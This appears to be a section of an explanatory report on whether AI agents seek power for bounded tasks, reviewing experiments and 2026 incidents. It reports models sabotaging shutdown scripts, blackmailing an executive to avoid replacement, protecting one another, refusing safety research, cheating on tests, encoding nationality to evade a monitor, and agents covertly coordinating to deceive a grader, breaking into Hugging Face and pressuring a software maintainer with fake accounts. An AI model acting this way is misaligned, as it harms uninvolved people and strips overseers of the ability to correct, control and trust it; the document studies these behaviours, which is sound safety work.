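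Another experiment concerned loan applications. The model had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Across five runs, the ordinary agent evaded the monitor and still did better than is possible without using nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through its tone. Given identical finances, it described a Welsh applicant, whose loan it should approve, more warmly than an English one. The MONA agent did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on the form made no difference to its decisions.

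The third setting was a small grid in which an agent gets 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for every step. A camera ends the game once it sees a box go in. An agent that first blocks the camera with one box can push in both, which earns a higher score unless the detour takes 100 steps or more. Agents learned to block the camera if they looked far enough ahead, but not if they considered only the next step.

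These experiments support the critics' central claim, because behaviour that depended on later steps didn't develop when credit stopped at the end of a step. The evidence is limited, since the language-model tasks had only two steps and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model by today's standards. It also concerns behaviour more than goals. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes the incentive to learn multi-step hacks but can't guarantee their absence, because a model may have picked up a character elsewhere that leads it to hack. The loan experiment also shows how much earlier habits can matter. The researchers once reversed the monitor by mistake and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still didn't do so, probably because it had been reluctant to before training.

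MONA is also easy to undo. When the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with the actual results of letting a fixed copy of the model finish the job, the smuggling came back. The method also loses good plans that the overseer can't recognise as good. The Go program AlphaGo once played a brilliant move that experts first took for a blunder, and MONA would have had great difficulty teaching it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for current systems.

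Mallen and Shlegeris add a more basic objection. Judging steps instead of outcomes makes training less likely to strengthen a desire for particular outcomes. But an agent that behaves well only to stay in use will do whatever the overseer approves of, so it fares equally well either way.

A model's reward hacking can also be limited to certain kinds of situations rather than to a length of time. Mallen and Shlegeris cite a model, trained by researchers at Anthropic, that hacks its rewards when writing code but behaves as intended in conversation. Something similar may be true of a released model. In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its test tasks, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR's scores don't feed back into the model's training, so the cheating can't have been an attempt to earn an update unless the model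 mistook the test for training. More likely, the model had learned to get tasks marked as passed and kept doing so even though the results didn't affect its training.

Such cheating is evidence against models learning the intended goal. It is weaker evidence about whether their goals extend beyond the task, because a model whose only goal is to have this task marked as passed would cheat in the same way as one with plans for the next decade.

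### Longer tasks

The tasks that agents can complete are getting longer very quickly. METR usually measures this length with the *50% time horizon*. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, this is how long a human expert takes on tasks that METR predicts an agent will complete half the time. To estimate it, METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks, runs the agent six times on each task, and fits a curve relating the agent's success to the human time.

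In November 2026 METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, the task length would grow tenfold in a year, from about one working week in late 2026 to ten in late 2027.

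The trend is more certain than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

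Cheating makes the figures even less certain. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR estimated about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. It considered none of these estimates robust. The gap between the lowest and the highest equals about 16 months of progress at the current rate.

A time horizon measures how hard a task is, and METR explicitly warns that it isn't the length of time an agent can act on its own. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR also counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, although an agent might take weeks to work through them. A time horizon is an even worse measure of how far ahead an agent's goals extend. An agent could spend all day on repairs that would take a person a week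 and have no goal beyond getting the tests to pass. Another could answer a question in five minutes as one small step in a plan lasting decades.

Task length could still influence goals through training. If developers score a whole project at the end, the incentivised episode is as long as the project, and training directly strengthens anything the agent does on the first day that improves the final score, which can include hoarding computing time. An agent trained on long projects will also have had more practice at predicting distant consequences, a skill it could use to pursue a long-range goal. Carlsmith concludes that training models on long-term goals makes them more likely to acquire goals that extend beyond the episode. METR's trend doesn't show that this is happening, because a model may learn from short episodes and manage long tasks by combining what it learned.

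Persistent memory can carry an agent's aims from one session to the next without any update to the network. Suppose an agent that manages a shop's stock leaves notes for its later sessions. If training scores each session separately, Monday's session gets no credit for a note that helps on Friday. But the notes are also selected for survival, since one that reads "keep this file" will probably still be there on Friday and one that reads "start afresh every day" may not. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a version in which every running copy of a model reads and writes the same memory, and the ideas that survive there shape what all the copies do. Some people worry that this favours long-range aims, since an agent with such aims has the most reason to influence the future. Mallen and Shlegeris consider current thinking on the subject quite speculative. Developers can at least read plain-language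 notes more easily than a network's parameters.

Agents that run projects are a harder problem for the critics, because the developer may want them to have goals that outlast the episode. Carlsmith considers a company that wants an agent to maximise long-term profit. The company can't wait ten years to compute an update, so it rewards decisions that look good for long-term profit. The agent might learn to want the approval. If the company judges decisions well enough, the agent might instead come to want the profit itself, and short episodes would then have produced a goal with no end date. Mallen and Shlegeris expect that AI companies may train research agents this way, since nobody can measure progress years ahead. Such an agent could end up wanting to advance the company's research in general.

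The critics' main reason is sound for an agent that fixes bugs and is scored by tests, but much weaker for one that developers are deliberately teaching to look ahead. Such agents become more commercially valuable as they learn to handle longer projects.

### Learning to game the grading

Graders are also least reliable on long projects. METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgement, and models did poorly on them. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR staff found none of the evaluations that models designed useful. When no test can check an answer, developers have to rely on someone's opinion of it, and a system can learn to influence that opinion.

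Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on human ratings, gave this worry a prominent place in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), he argued that training rewards models for a high score rather than for real help, and that more complex systems are learning to game the grading. His example was a Claude agent that, in a safety test, invented a supporter to win over a human who stood in its way.

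He opened the lectures by saying that the risk of an AI takeover within three years is high. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless*. In an interview the following week, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than 1%. According to the interview's introduction, he thinks fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

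These are one expert's judgements, and they rest on the speed of progress as well as on gaming. But the argument about grading matters here because it doesn't require a goal that outlasts the task. An agent that wants only a passing score on its current task faces the same choice as the coffee robot and the vaccine system. Tampering with the grader is rarely worth the risk if the agent would almost certainly pass honestly. But even an unreliable trick can be worth trying on an ambitious project that the agent would probably fail otherwise.

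Tampering with a grader is much less drastic than taking over the world, and developers can easily give an AI a passing score. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that unintended wants of this kind are dangerous only when the best way for an AI to satisfy them is to get around its developers' control. The essay therefore suggests that developers satisfy them. If the agent gets its passing score whatever it does, it has nothing to gain by seizing the grader. However, it may also have less reason to do the work, and the offer would have little effect on an agent with aims beyond the score.

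## How current AI agents behave on limited tasks

Agents have already broken rules for something as small as a passing score. An agent that disables its off switch halfway through a maths test might do so for several reasons. It may have worked out, like Russell's coffee robot, that it can't finish the test if someone switches it off. It may have read its instructions as putting the test ahead of the shutdown. Or it may be repeating a habit that training rewarded, such as finding a way past every obstacle.

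Experimenters can partly separate these explanations by changing the setup. An agent that resists only to complete its task should stop resisting once the task is done. An agent that misread its instructions should stop when given clear ones, and one that resists out of habit should also resist when doing so doesn't help it.

### Shutdown in the middle of a maths test

The best-known experiment of this kind comes from Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents. In 2025 they gave 13 language models a series of easy maths problems. Partway through, as Thorstad describes, they told each model that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions. Some models, including OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, sabotaged the shutdown, and the highest rate in any version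 of the test was 97%.

How often models sabotaged the shutdown script depended heavily on the model and the wording of the instructions. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged it when the instructions didn't mention shutdown, and sometimes did so even when told to allow shutdown. But Thorstad argues that most of the results for twelve of the models could well count as evidence against widespread resistance to shutdown.

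Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind built a similar test, in which the model had to hand in all its answers at the end. An early shutdown would therefore waste the work it had already done. They ran each version 1,000 times with the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| What the experimenters did | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| Gave no advance warning of the shutdown | 7% |
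| Warned that a shutdown might come and told the model to allow it | 84% |
| Said that allowing shutdown came before every other instruction | 100% |
| Said this, and added that they would wipe the model and replace it with a newer one | 100% |
| Asked it to shut down only after it had handed in its answers | 100% |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as a failure to comply, so the 7% in the first row doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. The model often just tried to hand in its answers early or save its work. With the clearest instructions, o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown either, in 500 runs each. Zero failures in 1,000 runs is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

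Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that it was unclear to the models which of two conflicting instructions took priority. Gemini's written reasoning supports this. In a third of the runs where Gemini received no warning and failed to comply, its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the challenge. There were fewer failures after a warning, but this possibility appeared in 89% of them.

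Palisade agreed that the models were trying to finish a task, not to survive, and said it had never claimed otherwise. But in its own tests, an equally emphatic instruction did not eliminate resistance. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also tried Palisade's clearer prompts in their own setup and found them less effective than the ones they had written. The effect of an instruction therefore depends heavily on its exact wording.

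The experiments therefore provide hardly any evidence that the models want to survive. They may still support instrumental convergence, because the last row of the table is what the thesis predicts for a bounded task. An agent that has submitted its answers has no further reason to stay on. In a discussion of the results, one commenter argued that the thesis never needed more than this, since an agent can work out afresh in each session that staying on helps with its task. Another replied that if developers can set a goal in a prompt, they can also set limits on it there. Both seem right, because the models did act to stay on so they could finish a few sums, and they stopped doing this when the instructions against it were clear enough.

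### Blackmail without a task

In the main scenario of Anthropic's study of *agentic misalignment*, also from 2025, a model handles email for a fictional company and learns that an executive is about to replace it and that the executive is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. In passages reproduced in an appendix to *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Anthropic reports that models from every major developer it tested showed some willingness to behave this way. At the time, Anthropic knew of no instance outside experiments.

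One variant of Anthropic's blackmail test is more direct evidence about lasting goals than the maths test is. Anthropic gave the models no explicit goal and told them that their replacement would have the same aims as they did. Most still resorted to blackmail. A model that cared only about getting the company's work done would have had no reason to prevent its replacement, since its successor would do the work at least as well.

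However, the models' reasoning points to several motives. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical. Others doubted the claim that the replacement had the same aims, which is a concern about the work rather than their own survival. Some invented rules that permitted them to protect themselves. Anthropic suspected a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the setup. The scenario also resembles many fictional stories, so a model that has learned their usual plots may follow one here without having any goal that lasts beyond the scenario.

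The rates can also mislead if models suspect a test. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of runs when it wrote that it thought the situation was real, compared with about 7% when it wrote that it was in a test. This makes it hard to argue that the model resorted to blackmail only because it thought it was in a test, though it doesn't prove that belief caused the difference.

Fortune (2026) reports that models in a 2026 University of California study acted to preserve one another, and did so more often when they had information that other models were present in the scenario. Instrumental reasoning explains little of this, because an agent rarely needs another model to survive to finish its own task. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned the pattern from human writing, in which people protect their loved ones and even strangers, or may have a general aversion to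 harming other agents. Either would be a learned tendency, and it could matter a lot if developers use AIs to monitor other AIs.

In 2025, He and colleagues investigated whether the way a model is trained affects its tendency to pursue unintended intermediate goals. Using a set of tests they built, called InstrumentalEval, they compared models trained directly by reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's o1, with models trained on human feedback. They expected direct reinforcement learning to produce more of these goals because it rewards whatever gets results. In one case, a model tasked with making money tried to copy itself, which is an instrumental goal in Omohundro's sense. However, the models also differed in ability and in many other aspects of their training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward.

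### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, much more capable agents broke into a real company. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to retrieve a secret string, called a flag, by exploiting a particular weakness in a program. Its instructions said that getting the flag any other way would count as failure. But exploiting the assigned weakness could not produce the flag in an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs.

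Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research investigated what the agents did (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They found that the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but discovered that they could leave messages in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything.

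These agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and expected a grader to read the records of their work and disqualify them for cheating, so they set out to deceive it. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, mainly to look for clues about how the grader worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, there was no such grader, and any agent could have passed by handing in the flag it had calculated.

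This incident closely resembles Bostrom's example of an agent that has made its million paperclips but can't be certain of it. The agents had the answer but were unsure whether it would count, so they used stolen credentials, outside computers and one another's help to become surer. The agents with impossible tasks also had little to lose, because honest work would have earned them nothing. Of the incidents so far, this is the clearest case of agents gaining resources and access for the sake of a bounded task.

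A literal reading of the instructions can't explain the agents' behaviour. They discussed the rule about permitted methods at length and went to great trouble to get around it. They also recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical. One agent called it malicious and did not take part, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in.

Other parts of the episode look more like habit than calculation. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, to find out something useful to the others. Recruiters looked for agents with little of their budget left and pressed them to volunteer. An agent that wanted only its own passing score would have refused. One researcher noted that the agents' training had sometimes required them to collaborate, which might explain why they treated requests on the board as instructions.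 The investigators' agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so this explanation remains a guess.

The agents obtained administrator rights over the software store and penetrated deep into Hugging Face's systems, which is a good deal of power for the task of finding a string of characters. They mostly used this access to look for information about the grader. An agent that coordinated much of the other work on the board sent others to look for a connection between Hugging Face's computers and the test itself, and seems to have given up on those computers when they found none. An agent seeking power for general purposes would have had reason to keep the access anyway.

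Even so, the project lasted longer than some of the agents in it. The agent that founded the board handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer went on to direct hundreds of others. Information and tools accumulated on the board while individual agents came and went. Evidently, many agents with short-term goals can together build something lasting, even if none of them cares what happens after its own task.

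The evidence has some large gaps. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although about 5% of the agents on the board were copies of that model. They couldn't question the model behind the other 95%, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype that was never intended for release. Most of the agents stopped suddenly on 12 July, probably because something outside the board ended their runs. Nobody knows what they would have done if they had found a reliable way to fool the grader.

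### Claude Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

Another incident came to light the same month at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with a definite goal, to retrieve a flag from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with an open internet connection and some safety filters switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

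In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted a malicious change to a software project unrelated to the exercise. It then created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept the change. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", so it might have mistakenly believed they were part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by using a full simulation to return the model to the moment before the attack. They edited the summary of its earlier work to include more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

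After about four such edits, Mythos 5 would usually say, if asked, that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. But when it continued the task without being asked, it attacked in every run, even with 16 edits. It mostly stopped only after the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

An honest mistake should have disappeared as the evidence grew. A direct order worked far better than facts, as it had with Gemini, but not every time. The comparison isn't quite fair to Mythos 5, because the order appeared in a summary of past work, which a model might treat as less authoritative than a user's instruction.

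Mythos 5's arguments were also one-sided. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have let the model carry on. For example, the model concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of guidance for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. It also became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated the longer it worked on the task. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task, but they describe their evidence about its cause as fairly indirect.

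Mythos 5 behaved more like a person with some scruples and a strong urge to finish, who finds a reason why the scruples don't apply, than like the ideal agent of the theoretical arguments. An ideal agent maximising its chance of getting the flag would have no need to deceive itself about the maintainer. It would accept that the maintainer was real and attack anyway, or hold back because it cared about the harm. This self-deception is a problem for safety plans that depend on what Carlsmith calls inhibition, because an agent's objection to harming real people doesn't protect them if it has convinced itself they aren't real.

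Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs in this experiment contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A learned habit of continuing with the task explains the other runs at least as well as a decision that the flag was worth the harm. UK AISI had also reported in July that it found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so the habit, if it is one, isn't limited to this experiment.

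Instructions played a larger part in four other incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them online. A model that believed what it had been told would have thought it was allowed to access its targets. However, Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic too found Mythos 5's reasoning biased towards the view that its targets were simulated, so the model may also have used the false instruction as an excuse.

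### How rates differ between models

To find out how common such attacks are, Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Each began with a summary of failed attempts, and each offered the model an outside party it could attack, such as the maintainer of a software project. The researchers counted how often a model went as far as trying to deliver malicious code. They also looked at the reasons that models gave when they held back:

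| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
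| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

All eight models had the same kind of bounded task, so the task alone can't explain why their scores ranged from 0% to 60%. Ability explains some of the variation. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it expected an attack to be impractical. A more capable model that reasoned the same way might well attack. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra took unsanctioned actions more often than either GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

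Among Claude models, attacking an outside party to get a flag went from the usual outcome to a rare one. A lack of ability can't explain the fall, because Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 came out after Mythos 5. Opus 5.5 was the only one of the eight models that never developed and tested an attack on an outside party, though like the others it often investigated outside parties.

Anthropic may have trained the behaviour away, as critics of the power-seeking argument would expect developers to be able to do, but the newer models are also better at noticing tests. In the exercises run by Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 suggested in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test of its alignment, while the more recent Claude models did so much more often. When the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, Mythos 5 identified it as at least partly a test of alignment in 45% of cases, again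 much less often than the newer models. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore do not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

Suppose Mythos 5.1 would attack as often as Mythos 5 when it didn't suspect a test of its alignment, and never when it did. For suspicion to explain the whole fall in the attack rate, from 60% to 0.3%, Mythos 5.1 would have to suspect such a test in about 99.5% of runs. That is a very high share, and the main reason it wrote down for not attacking was that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. But a model can suspect a test without writing it down, so these results don't show how much of the fall comes from better training.

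Suspicion can also raise the rates. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tools' results were fabricated, and an agent that thinks nothing is real may attack more freely. GPT-6 Astra's attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, but its 32% rate may overstate how often it would attack real people, while the figures for the newest Claude models may understate how often they would.

### Looking for longer plans

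An agent that cheats for a flag or takes a stray password has not shown that it wants power after the task. Testing for that requires situations where an action would benefit the agent only later. For example, an agent that wanted lasting influence would have good reason to sabotage research that might let people control it or its successors. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested four frontier models as coding assistants inside an AI lab and found no confirmed case of such sabotage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, but open refusal is a poor way to gain influence because the people in charge notice at once and can give the work to another model.

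In a far larger search for further incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts from its own tests and training for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is good evidence that serious break-ins are rare among those transcripts, but a search for unauthorised access wouldn't necessarily catch an agent that was making itself useful while it waited for a better opportunity.

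The blackmail scenario comes closest to testing self-preservation as an end in itself, but the agent in it faces a threat only hours away. Anthropic suggested that agents could conceivably act much earlier, against people who don't yet threaten them, and left this to later work. A test of that behaviour would be hard to build because it must offer the agent a believable chance at power it could use long after its task is over. The models most capable of making such long-term plans are also the most likely to recognise the offer as a test.
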